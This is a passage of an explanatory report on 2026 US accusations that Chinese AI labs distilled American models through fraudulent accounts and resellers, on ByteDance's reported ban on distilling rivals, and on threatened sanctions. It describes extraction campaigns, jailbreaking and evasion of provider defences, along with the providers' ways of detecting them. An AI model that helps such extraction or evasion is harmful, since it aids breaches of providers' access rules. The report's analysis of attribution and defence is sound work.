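# US accusations and sanction threats over AI distillation, and ByteDance's refusal to distill rival models

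## ByteDance, distillation and the August 2026 reports

In the first week of August 2026, US and Chinese news outlets reported that Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese internet company ByteDance, had told its AI researchers not to improve their models by distilling competitors' models, which means training on those models' outputs. Washington and Beijing were already quarrelling over distillation. American officials and AI companies accused Chinese developers of using it to copy American models, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned that Chinese companies could face financial sanctions or be put on a trade blacklist. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had accused several Chinese companies by name, but not ByteDance. Still, ByteDance had a worse history with Washington than most of the companies Anthropic named, because of years of argument over TikTok,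 which it owned.

### The company and its AI team

ByteDance was founded in 2012 and has its headquarters in Beijing. It runs TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. The Information's company profile, *ByteDance*, lists Zhang as founder and Liang Rubo as chief executive. Liang took over as chief executive from Zhang in 2021. The South China Morning Post's *AI takes priority at TikTok owner ByteDance* reported in 2024 that Zhang still held major sway at the company and spent a lot of time studying AI. An instruction from Zhang therefore carries weight even though Zhang is no longer chief executive.

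These researchers belong to Seed, the team that builds the models behind Doubao, ByteDance's AI assistant. Doubao had more than 200 million daily users by August, according to *字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型* (陈 and 高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet LatePost. Seed is a separate unit whose head reports directly to top management and whose staff have their own share scheme, according to *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026).

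Seed's video generator, Seedance 2.0, quickly won recognition as one of the best in the world, but its language model Seed 2.0, released in February 2026, got a lukewarm reception from the market. 陈 and 高 compared Seed 2.0 with models from two much smaller Chinese companies, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and Moonshot. Zhipu's GLM-5 came out at almost the same time and drew comparisons with Anthropic's best models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July and came close to the leading closed models abroad. Seed had more computing power than either company, but by the summer its language models were behind both, so refusing to take shortcuts was a greater disadvantage than it would have been for a team in the lead.

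### How distillation works

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually stronger. An engineer first assembles a large set of prompts in areas where the student is weak, such as coding, mathematics or operating other software. A script sends the prompts to the teacher and stores its answers, along with its written reasoning when that is available. Engineers commonly filter out incorrect calculations and code that fails its tests. The student then trains on the remaining pairs of prompts and answers, learning to predict each answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

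Write $x$ for a prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the teacher's answer, and $p_\theta$ for the probabilities that the student, whose parameters are $\theta$, assigns to the next token. When the teacher returns only text, the training loss for that pair is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta\left(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}\right)$$

This is the negative log-probability that the student assigns to the teacher's tokens. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the total over all the pairs.

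Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 6 and the teacher answers in three tokens: "60", "+42", "=102". Before training, the student gives those tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, each conditional on the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 + 1.61 + 0.11 = 2.41. The second token contributes most of the loss, so training has the strongest effect on it. If the probabilities rise to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.95, the loss falls to about 0.79, and the chance that the student produces the whole answer unaided rises from 9% to about 46%. The student has learned the method (split 17 into 10 and 7, multiply each by 6, add) as well as the answer, without anyone at its company having to write the method down.

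The formula does not use the teacher's parameters, so anyone who can get text out of a model can distil it, even if its parameters are secret.

*消息称张一鸣反对通过蒸馏手段来提升字节 AI 模型能力* (杨, 2026) explains that distillation saves a great deal of training time and computing because a new model can learn the reasoning steps of an existing frontier model directly, without relying only on raw and curated data. Zhu Wenjia, a ByteDance manager, is responsible for post-training, the stage after a model has learned from a large body of general text in pretraining. In a December 2026 speech, Zhu said that adding a few trillion tokens of good distilled data during post-training makes a model's abilities jump. *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！* (王, 2026) reproduced the text of the speech for the financial paper STAR Market Daily.

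In the same speech, Zhu described two drawbacks of distillation. The first is that it makes a developer's own pretraining harder to evaluate. Developers judge pretraining partly by how well the finished model performs, and if borrowed answers improve that model anyway, the team can no longer tell whether its pretraining was good. This is a familiar problem in any experiment where two things change at once, though a team with spare computing power could partly get round it by training a second version without the distilled data. The second drawback is that distilling reasoning depends on being able to read it. Zhu expects future models to do more of their thinking in internal states that never become text, which would leave less for a student model to copy.

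### Whose model is the teacher

In self-distillation, a company uses its own model as the teacher, typically a large one, to train a smaller "student" model that is cheaper to run. *反蒸馏* (胡说成理, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, calls this everyday work at every leading laboratory, and nobody objects to it. The dispute is over rival distillation, in which the teacher belongs to another company, although both practices use the same loss function and the finished students may look no different.

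胡说成理 suspects that ByteDance is also wary of self-distillation. Its only evidence is that Seed released two base versions of its Seed-OSS models in August 2025, one pretrained on data that included model-written instructions and one without them. Seed's reason was that such data might affect later research. This is weak evidence, as the commentary partly admits, because it shows only that the team was aware of a side effect, and every leading laboratory trains on synthetic (model-written) data. Zhu's speech suggests the opposite. Zhu cited industry guesses that the leading American laboratories pretrain on nearly 200 trillion tokens, at least half of them synthetic, and counted this among the advantages ByteDance had yet to match.

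The distiller's access to the teacher also matters. Outsiders can query a closed model, such as Claude, only through its owner's service. They need accounts and must accept terms of use, and the owner can monitor their traffic and cut it off. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A distiller can run it on its own servers without opening accounts or evading geographic blocks, and only has to consider the licence. It can also see the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token, while a closed service may return only the token it generated. If both models split text into the same tokens, the student can train to match all those probabilities and learn more from each prompt.

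The American accusations concern closed American models, but Seed may have been more tempted to distill the open-weight models of its Chinese competitors. 杨 notes that ByteDance is the only major Chinese AI company whose language models are almost all proprietary, while its peers concentrate on open ones. Every strong release by a competitor thus gave Seed a model it could distill for free, and according to ByteDance employees, each one revived the argument inside Seed over whether to start distilling.

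### The July meeting

Zhang spoke at an all-hands meeting of Seed in the second half of July 2026. 陈 and 高 wrote on 6 August that Zhang and Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed, had convened the meeting two weeks earlier. Zhang had rarely spoken at the team's meetings. According to 杨, other managers were explaining why the company would not use distillation to get ahead, and Zhang then joined in. If that order is right, Zhang was backing a position that management already held, which fits other insiders' claim that the policy went back to 2023.

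Nearly every outlet repeated Zhang's remark that the company should accept losing "some short-term gains" in pursuit of its long-term goals. Zhang did not say what those goals were, and much of the later disagreement about motive stems from that omission.

陈 and 高 give the fullest account of the rest. Zhang told the team that training large models is hard and that they should not be too anxious. The company could accept trailing the industry for a while, so long as Seed aimed for the upper limit of intelligence and a place among the world's best. Zhang said coding was the key direction for now, but it was only one of the current hot topics and the team should not simply follow it. Zhang praised Seedance as a model with its own character and wanted more work like it. Zhang argued that distillation improves a model in the short run but essentially copies abilities Claude already has, so a company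 that relies on it can keep getting closer to Claude but will struggle to pass it.

Zhang's claim is roughly right as a description of the loss function. On average over the teacher's answers, the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so imitation alone trains the student to match the teacher. But a company that distils may still overtake its teacher. Filtering removes some of the teacher's mistakes, and a developer can train the distilled student further by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. Zhang's claim is better read as a prediction that a team that habitually relies on someone else's model will not learn how to build a better one. Zhu made a similar argument in December, saying that a team without a coherent method and experience of its own has little basis for original work.

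### Who reported it, and on whose word

The Information broke the story on 5 August with *ByteDance’s Founder Rules Out Distillation on AI Models*. Shopifreaks' *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming rules out distillation on its AI models* (2026) credits the report to Juro Osawa and Qianer Liu, and 杨 writes that their sources for the meeting were two ByteDance employees. "People close to the company" also told the reporters that one reason for the stance was ByteDance's history with the US government over TikTok, a passage that Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern* quotes directly. A day later, the Shopifreaks headline presented that history as the reason rather than one reason.

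The Paper (澎湃新闻), a state-backed outlet in Shanghai, followed with its own account on 6 August, which survives in a credited repost titled *大模型竞争白热化*. It cites a ByteDance insider, repeats the line about short-term gains, and adds that Zhang wanted model-building to rest on long-termism and delayed gratification rather than on using other people's output to gain a momentary leaderboard ranking. It also reports that company policy strictly forbids distilling open-source models, and that ByteDance uses technical checks on API traffic (the channel through which software queries a model) to tighten the restriction.

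The Beijing News ran the same material that afternoon. *张一鸣：字节seed不会依赖AI蒸馏技术改进模型* (罗, 2026) also cites a ByteDance insider, and its sentences on long-termism, the prohibition and the API checks match those in 澎湃新闻 almost word for word. Separate interviews do not usually produce identical sentences, so one insider or one prepared text most likely supplied both papers, and the two reports should count as a single piece of evidence. Neither paper reports that ByteDance wanted the remarks in print.

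Two more Chinese accounts appeared the same day with their own sources. LatePost published the report by 陈 and 高, and the technology journalist Luo Yihang wrote an account for the outlet Guixinren that reached English readers through Pekingnology. Luo's anonymous sources confirmed the July remarks but contradicted The Information on the motive, saying TikTok had "almost zero" weight in the decision.

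Most of the world learned of the story from Reuters, which also published on 6 August and had no source of its own inside ByteDance. Its article relays The Paper's account, including Zhang's call for "long-termism and delayed gratification", then describes the accusations by Washington and American AI firms, Bessent's warning, and Beijing's reply, which accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures. Reuters chose to add this political context; nothing it took from The Paper, including Zhang's quoted words, mentions the United States. Semafor's *ByteDance forbids distillation of rival AI models* (2026) added the same context that evening but noted that Anthropic had not accused ByteDance.

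Headlines that day and the next used "forbids" and "banned". TechNode was more careful, noting that the original report described Zhang speaking to one team and didn't mention a ban covering all of ByteDance and all kinds of distillation. That caution is fair and still applies, but the Chinese accounts go beyond a statement of intent. They describe an internal ban on training Seed's models on rivals' outputs, with self-distillation still allowed. From here on, "the no-distillation rule" refers to this ban. In August, the details of what it forbids came from anonymous sources. One named executive, Liang, publicly denied that month that outside pressure was behind the decision, according to 胡说成理.

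Zhu, a Seed manager, explained the refusal on the record in a speech on 3 December, at the award ceremony for ByteDance's research scholarships. Seed published the text on its official account. 邓 and 张 call it the first time since Seed's founding that one of its managers had publicly explained the team's technical thinking. Zhu confirmed that the company had discussed distillation internally, had recognised it as the easiest way to a strong model within months, and had decided against it. Evidence of the refusal therefore no longer depends on leaks, although the evidence for Zhang's exact words in July and for the API checks still does.

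## How the US accusations were built

The American case against Chinese AI developers began with OpenAI's and Anthropic's records of who had been querying their models. OpenAI complained to Congress on 12 February 2026, and Anthropic published its own accusation eleven days later. By September, three US security agencies had issued a longer list of offenders. Hardly any of the underlying records are public, so the strength of the case depends on how reliably a company can trace traffic on its servers to a particular Chinese laboratory.

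### What OpenAI and Anthropic alleged

In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a low-cost model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI began raising concerns in private shortly afterwards, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). A year later it sent a memo to the House committee that deals with competition with China. Reporting for Reuters, Seetharaman and Arámburo quote the memo's charge that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work. OpenAI had detected what it called "new, obfuscated methods" of getting past its defences. The law and policy journal Just Security reports that OpenAI attributed these methods to DeepSeek employees. In the passage that Defense One (2026) quotes, OpenAI described the evidence as "indicative of ongoing attempts" to distill, a weaker claim than saying that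 a particular DeepSeek model contains OpenAI's work.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, dated 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and the Shanghai developer MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 670 exchanges per account. Anthropic does not sell commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, and it alleged that the three laboratories gained access through resellers who run large numbers of accounts.

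The total was split very unevenly: Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the company American officials mention most, therefore accounted for less than 1% of the traffic. Anthropic counted only "hundreds" of accounts for Moonshot. If that means fewer than a thousand, those accounts averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, about five times the overall average.

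According to Anthropic, all three laboratories wanted Claude's strongest skills: writing code, using other software, and agentic reasoning (carrying out a long task in steps with little supervision). DeepSeek's requests were more varied. Some asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer, which is the most useful material for a student model. Others asked for politically safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to avoid censored subjects. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. A developer can use such grades as a reward signal, which makes its model more likely to repeat high-scoring answers. Because the student learns from the teacher's judgement without copying its sentences, this counts as distillation only in a broad sense.

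Anthropic made its largest allegation in a letter of 10 June to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. It blamed operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, and with Qwen, Alibaba's AI laboratory. A Reuters report carried by Euronext (2026) puts the activity at more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, citing a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg, adds that it also went to White House officials and that the operators targeted software engineering and agentic reasoning. Anthropic published the February figures on its own website, whereas the Alibaba figures became public through press reports of the letter.

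The Alibaba figures work out to about 1,150 exchanges per account, 70% more than in February. Over 45 days, that is about 26 exchanges a day per account and 640,000 a day in total. A programmer who uses Claude at work could easily send 26 requests in a morning, so if the traffic was spread at all evenly, hardly any of these accounts would have looked unusual on its own.

### From traffic to a company's name

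Anthropic therefore looks for groups of accounts. Its post gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and back its findings with complete reasoning. A bank might send the same prompt, but Anthropic treats it as a sign of distillation when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill. Shared payment methods and matching timing help tie the accounts together. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic saw synchronised traffic, which it interpreted as an attempt to spread the load.

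It can be hard to tell who is behind a coordinated group of accounts, particularly when a reseller holds them. Anthropic attributed each campaign using network addresses, technical traces of the servers involved, and metadata, which is the information sent with a request besides its text. In some cases, other companies that had seen the same behaviour on their own platforms helped. Anthropic traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched the metadata in Moonshot's traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the requests with the company's published product plans. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

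Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in all three attributions, though each step in reasoning from traffic to an accusation can be wrong. The evidence against MiniMax is the most persuasive because it includes very high traffic volume, a product schedule that outsiders can look up, and a sudden change in behaviour that an ordinary customer would have little reason to make.

Resellers are the most obvious problem. Anthropic found one network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. A loose rule for deciding which of these requests belong to the laboratory would inflate the count. A reseller could also store the answers and sell them to several developers, so a company that trained on them might never have sent a request.

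Knowing who sent the requests does not establish their purpose. Engineers also send thousands of similar prompts when they compare a new model with Claude on standard test problems, and a busy laboratory could plausibly reach 150,000 exchanges this way. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic points to requests for politically safe rewrites, which someone running a test would have little need for. Ordinary office use can also be mistaken for distillation. The US agencies later alleged that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development as well as for distillation. Both uses break Anthropic's access rules and involve a lot of code, but only distillation trains a rival model.

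Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and once sat on OpenAI's board, told senators that many of the ways to clamp down on distillation would probably also flag legitimate customers (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

Even if Anthropic correctly identifies who collected its models' answers and why, it can see the answers leave its servers but not how they are used. Only the developer knows whether the answers survived filtering, which model it trained on them and how much they helped. Tests on finished models may reveal some of this, but none of Anthropic's three February attributions relied on them.

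Anthropic's February post gives totals and descriptions but no logs that outsiders could check, although Anthropic said it was publishing to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome. There are decent reasons to withhold logs, since releasing them would expose other customers and help distillers avoid detection. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it supports limits on chip exports to China and argued in the post that distillation strengthens the case for them. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but readers have to rely on Anthropic for them, and it competes with the companies it accused.

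### Washington takes up the charge

The White House joined in on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, who heads its Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent a memorandum to the heads of government departments. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) lists it as NSTM-4. Kratsios accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale campaigns to extract the abilities of American models, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. He said the campaigns used proxy accounts and jailbreaking, which means wording a prompt so that a model does what its owner trained it to refuse. Defense One noted that the memorandum accused no company by name. Kratsios promised that the administration would work with American AI companies to identify the activity, which suggests that it expected much of the information to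 come from them.

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) discussed the memorandum alongside the OpenAI and Anthropic complaints, which it closely resembles. Kratsios wrote on X of "tens of thousands of proxies", two months after Anthropic had counted 24,000 accounts. The similarity may be a coincidence, and the government may have had its own sources, but Kratsios did not describe any.

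A day later, the State Department named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a cable to American embassies and consulates. Anthropic had accused the same three companies in February. Satter, who saw the cable for Reuters, reports that it instructed diplomats to raise the extraction and distillation of American models with foreign governments, and that a separate message had gone to Beijing. The cable was partly meant to "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up". A governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai interprets it as the point where Washington brought a domestic policy agenda into diplomacy, reframing an old complaint about stolen intellectual property as one about distillation.

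On 5 June the White House issued a national security memorandum that requires agencies to partner with private companies against malicious distillation, according to Caixin Global. Anthropic wrote its letter about Alibaba five days later. The memorandum gave companies an official channel for their findings, so later government accusations may rest on the companies' evidence rather than separate evidence.

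Kratsios made the most specific claim of the summer on 22 July, when he wrote on X, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" for its K3 model. The Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology* quoted the post. Fable was then Anthropic's newest model. CyberScoop reported that Kratsios also alleged Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation of American models. Kratsios did not explain in the post where the information came from.

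Moonshot could have used Fable's answers to train K3, but only late in the model's development. Fable came out in June (Nusca, 2026, in Fortune's technology newsletter), and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) mentions that restrictions on Fable 5 began on 12 June. If they shut Moonshot out, it had at most twelve days to collect answers. At the daily rate Anthropic alleged against Alibaba, twelve days would yield about 7.7 million exchanges, more than double what Anthropic had attributed to Moonshot in February, so collecting the data was feasible. But Moonshot must have done most of the work on K3 before June. Fable's answers could have improved the model in its last weeks of training but could not have supplied its basic abilities, although earlier Claude models might have contributed to those.

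### The September advisory

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI gathered these claims into a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses six companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun (another Shanghai developer) and Z.AI (Zhipu), of taking "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies add that this was "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that knowing about the campaigns is much less than directing them.

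The agencies list the models each company allegedly distilled and the skills it sought. They write that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 for K3, repeating Kratsios's claim, and add that it used GPT-4o for the earlier K2. Alibaba allegedly distilled Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025, months before the campaign described in Anthropic's letter, to improve its models' software engineering and customer-service dialogue. The agencies also say that MiniMax used Claude and Gemini for M2, that StepFun used a range of Claude and GPT models for Step 4, and that Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by the middle of 2026.

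Several of these details go beyond what OpenAI or Anthropic had alleged publicly. The advisory adds StepFun and Z.AI to the companies named, and Google's and xAI's models to the targets. The agencies may have had their own intelligence, or the companies may have told them more than they told the public. Caixin describes OpenAI and Anthropic as strong advocates of the investigation. The entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot list models and skills without explaining how the agencies traced the requests, so it is unclear how much the advisory confirms the companies' findings and how much it repeats them.

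Some of the details also look careless. The agencies allege that DeepSeek distilled about a dozen models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of that September. R1 came out in January 2025, before any Claude model on the list was public. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released later, but the entry mentions only R1 and V3. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which Moonshot could have used as a teacher without a fraudulent account or a reseller. These slips do not disprove the main charge, but they are a reason not to rely on any single line of the advisory, whose authority comes partly from its detail.

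The agencies also call DeepSeek's best-known figure, the $5.6 million training cost quoted from its V3 technical report, misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained by distillation. The report limited the figure to the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, including those on data. Commentators who took it as the full cost of developing a frontier model were therefore wrong, whether or not DeepSeek used distillation.

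The agencies advise American companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that the data is less useful. The Next Web objects that an innocent customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to find out. Given the attribution problems described above, this would surely happen to some people.

### Who is on the lists

ByteDance is missing from all of the accusations, as far as their contents are public.

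| Date in 2026 | Accuser | Companies accused | ByteDance named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | OpenAI, memo to a House committee | DeepSeek | No |
| 23 February | Anthropic, public post | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | No |
| 23 April | White House, memorandum | None by name | No |
| 24 April | State Department, cable | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | No |
| 10 June | Anthropic, letter to two senators | Alibaba | No |
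| 22 July | Michael Kratsios, post on X | Moonshot | No |
| 8 September | NSA, CISA and FBI, advisory | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.AI | No |

Some coverage made too much of the fact that Anthropic had not accused ByteDance. By August, Anthropic had accused four companies, and StepFun and Z.AI were not among them either. The headline of *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) nevertheless called ByteDance the one Chinese lab that Anthropic had not accused. StepFun and Z.AI both appeared in the September advisory a month later.

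The advisory does not clear ByteDance either. In the attribution section, the agencies write of "China-based AI companies, including" the six, so the list may not be complete. They also claim that China's AI sector as a whole has turned to distillation, without exempting any company. ByteDance could be absent because Seed kept to the no-distillation rule, because American companies missed some traffic or could not identify who was behind it, or because the agencies named only their strongest cases.

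### Denials and silence

The accused companies have mostly not replied. TechInformed found that none of the three laboratories in Anthropic's February post had responded publicly by the time of its report. Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters in June, and Moonshot had not responded to Kratsios's claim when Park (2026) wrote about it in *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted 'Covert Industrial Distillation' of Anthropic's Fable*. The Next Web's account of the September advisory included no comment from any of the six companies in the advisory. This silence is weak evidence either way, because a lawyer would probably advise it whether or not the charge was true.

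Satter recalls that DeepSeek had earlier said V3's training data came from crawling the web and that it had not intentionally used synthetic data generated by OpenAI. This denial is narrow. The web is full of text that people produced with ChatGPT, so DeepSeek could have collected OpenAI output unintentionally, and the statement does not cover R1 or the use of Claude.

Most of the arguing on China's side has come from the government. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the charges "groundless" in April. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) introduces the July statement in which Beijing rejected the claim about K3. The Commerce Ministry answered the September advisory within a day, saying the allegation had "neither a factual nor a legal basis", according to the translation by Sinocism (2026). It called distillation a neutral method that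 developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of using national security as a pretext for seeking a monopoly. It also complained that some American AI companies impose unfair terms on users, such as broad geographic restrictions, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

The ministry said very little about the facts and did not discuss the accounts, the exchanges or any of the six companies. Its insistence that distillation is normal is hard to reconcile with its denial that the alleged campaigns took place. Its charge of double standards is stronger, but only partly holds. The ministry pointed out that American companies' own research reports disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models. Those models are open, whereas Anthropic's complaint is about closed models, fraudulent accounts and broken terms. The comparison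 does show that distillation itself is not an offence, which the American agencies also concede.

The ministry's legal point is better supported. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property compliance told Caixin that American companies lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation in a way a court could apply. Toner described the alleged conduct as a breach of the companies' terms of service, which is a contractual matter. Breach of contract is a good reason to close an account, but an odd basis for an accusation of theft between governments. Toner also allowed that recreating a competitor's training data might count as obtaining a trade secret by improper means, a question that remains open.

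Beijing seems to have been a little more flexible in private. American and Chinese officials discussed distillation in Chengdu in July, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne. US Commerce Department officials warned that some of the collecting could amount to intellectual-property theft. A US official said their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as a standard technique but were open to acting where theft had occurred. The Chinese officials made no concrete commitment.

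American industry is also divided. On 24 July Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, published a letter that Meta, Microsoft, Dell and the model-sharing company Hugging Face had also signed. Caixin reports that the signatories asked policymakers not to confuse legitimate ways of developing models with unauthorised data collection, and to deal with unlawful extraction through targeted legal and commercial rules. In August Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and drew attention to its use of distillation in training. These companies have commercial interests too, since Nvidia sells chips for training models and Hugging Face depends on open models.

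### How much distillation explains

Besides alleging that Chinese companies distill, the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of how the six build models. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale alone cannot support that inference, because a company may run a huge campaign and gain little from it, or make a cheap addition to a model it could have built anyway. Anthropic made the more moderate claim that Chinese laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on what they take from American models.

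Reuters found the same disagreement in November. A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and named engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other causes. All three sources were anonymous and each had a side, so their statements are mainly evidence of what the two sides believe.

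Toner is the more useful witness because she was critical of Chinese conduct and still rejected the strong claim. She testified that there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distill American models, but that distillation is unlikely to be the sole or even the primary factor in their ability to follow so closely. She also warned that the public evidence does not show how large its role is. Toner explained that a distiller cannot copy a model wholesale, because distillation supplies training data and a developer still needs its own algorithms, hardware and staff. In written testimony to a House committee the same month, Chan described distillation as one of several ways Chinese laboratories cope with a shortage of computing power. Another is quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer digits so that it runs on less hardware. Moonshot built quantization into one of its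 K2 models from the start.

In its February and June allegations, Anthropic attributed a total of about 45 million exchanges to four companies. If Claude's replies averaged 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, that makes about 90 billion tokens. Zhu Wenjia of Seed said in December that a model's abilities jump with "a few trillion" tokens of good distilled data. To reach three trillion, the replies would have had to average about 67,000 tokens each. Either the campaigns Anthropic caught are a small part of what these companies collected, or distilled American data is not the main source of their progress, or a much smaller quantity than Zhu had in mind is enough if it is well chosen.

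Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other records, which offer some support for the last possibility. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them, which gave them 10,750 examples for further training of an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In a third paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for groups of AI agents working on programming problems.

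These papers are valuable evidence because the people who did the distilling described it themselves, so the evidence does not depend on anyone's usage logs. The papers establish beyond reasonable doubt that Chinese researchers, including some at Alibaba, have trained models on OpenAI's outputs. They do not show that fraudulent accounts were involved, and because they concern research projects and smaller models, they do not show what a flagship such as K3 was trained on. The Shanghai researchers also cautioned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. Zhang Yiming made much the same argument to Seed in July.

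The State Department's cable also complicates the strong claim. The department told diplomats that distilled models appear to perform comparably on selected benchmarks but "do not replicate the full performance of the original system". If so, distillation explains part of the apparent narrowing of the gap, and any real narrowing needs another explanation. American officials can hold both views, but each somewhat weakens the other.

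A proper answer would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, and comparing the results. Only the accused companies could do that, and they may not have, because a second run would use scarce computing power. For now, Toner's estimate fits the evidence better than the agencies' does. Distillation has helped several Chinese developers, probably by a useful amount, but nobody outside those companies can say how much.

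## The sanctions threatened and what each would do to ByteDance

On 21 July 2026, five days after Moonshot released K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to punish Chinese AI companies for distillation. Over two days he named two possible measures, financial sanctions and the Entity List. Financial sanctions freeze a company's US-linked assets and bar Americans from dealing with it at all. The Entity List is weaker and only stops a company from receiving US-controlled goods, software and technology without a licence. ByteDance could survive being put on the Entity List, though its AI work would suffer somewhat. Financial sanctions would endanger most of what it does outside China.

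### What Bessent said

Bessent first made the threat in an interview with Fox Business. He said the administration supported open-source models but not the theft of intellectual property, and that it would check whether Chinese models had taken anything from American ones. SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) quotes him as saying that if they had, "we have the ability to sanction them because of this theft". In a post on X the next day, he added the Entity List to his threat. Trivium China's *US and China to clash over Chinese open models* (2026) describes the post as a sharper version of the warning.

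The post put both measures "on the table" for cases in which Chinese firms carried out covert, industrial-scale distillation attacks that "cross the line into IP theft". According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the US trade representative and a senior State Department official made similar accusations that week, while Kratsios of the White House praised "legitimate" distillation for producing smaller, more efficient models. Nobody specified what separates legitimate distillation from IP theft.

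As evidence, Bessent also claimed that officials were finding "watermarks" of American language models on many Chinese ones, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology. It is unclear whether he meant the word in its technical sense. A developer can watermark text by using a secret key to mark half of the possible next tokens as preferred at each step, then nudging the model slightly towards them. Readers don't notice the difference, but a model trained on the watermarked text can pick up a weaker form of the same preference, which the developer can detect by counting preferred tokens. In 10,000 tokens of ordinary text, about 5,000 should be preferred, with a standard deviation of 50. If a Chinese model's text contained 5,200, that would be four standard deviations above the expected number, which would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tries.

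Bessent may have meant something looser than a watermark, such as Chinese models that identify themselves as Claude. Either trace would be weaker evidence of distillation than it seems, because a developer can pick up American models' answers by crawling the web. OpenAI, which would hold the key to any watermark in its own models, was more cautious than the Treasury. Its co-founder Greg Brockman said on 22 July that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had drawn on GPT systems.

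### Financial sanctions under emergency powers

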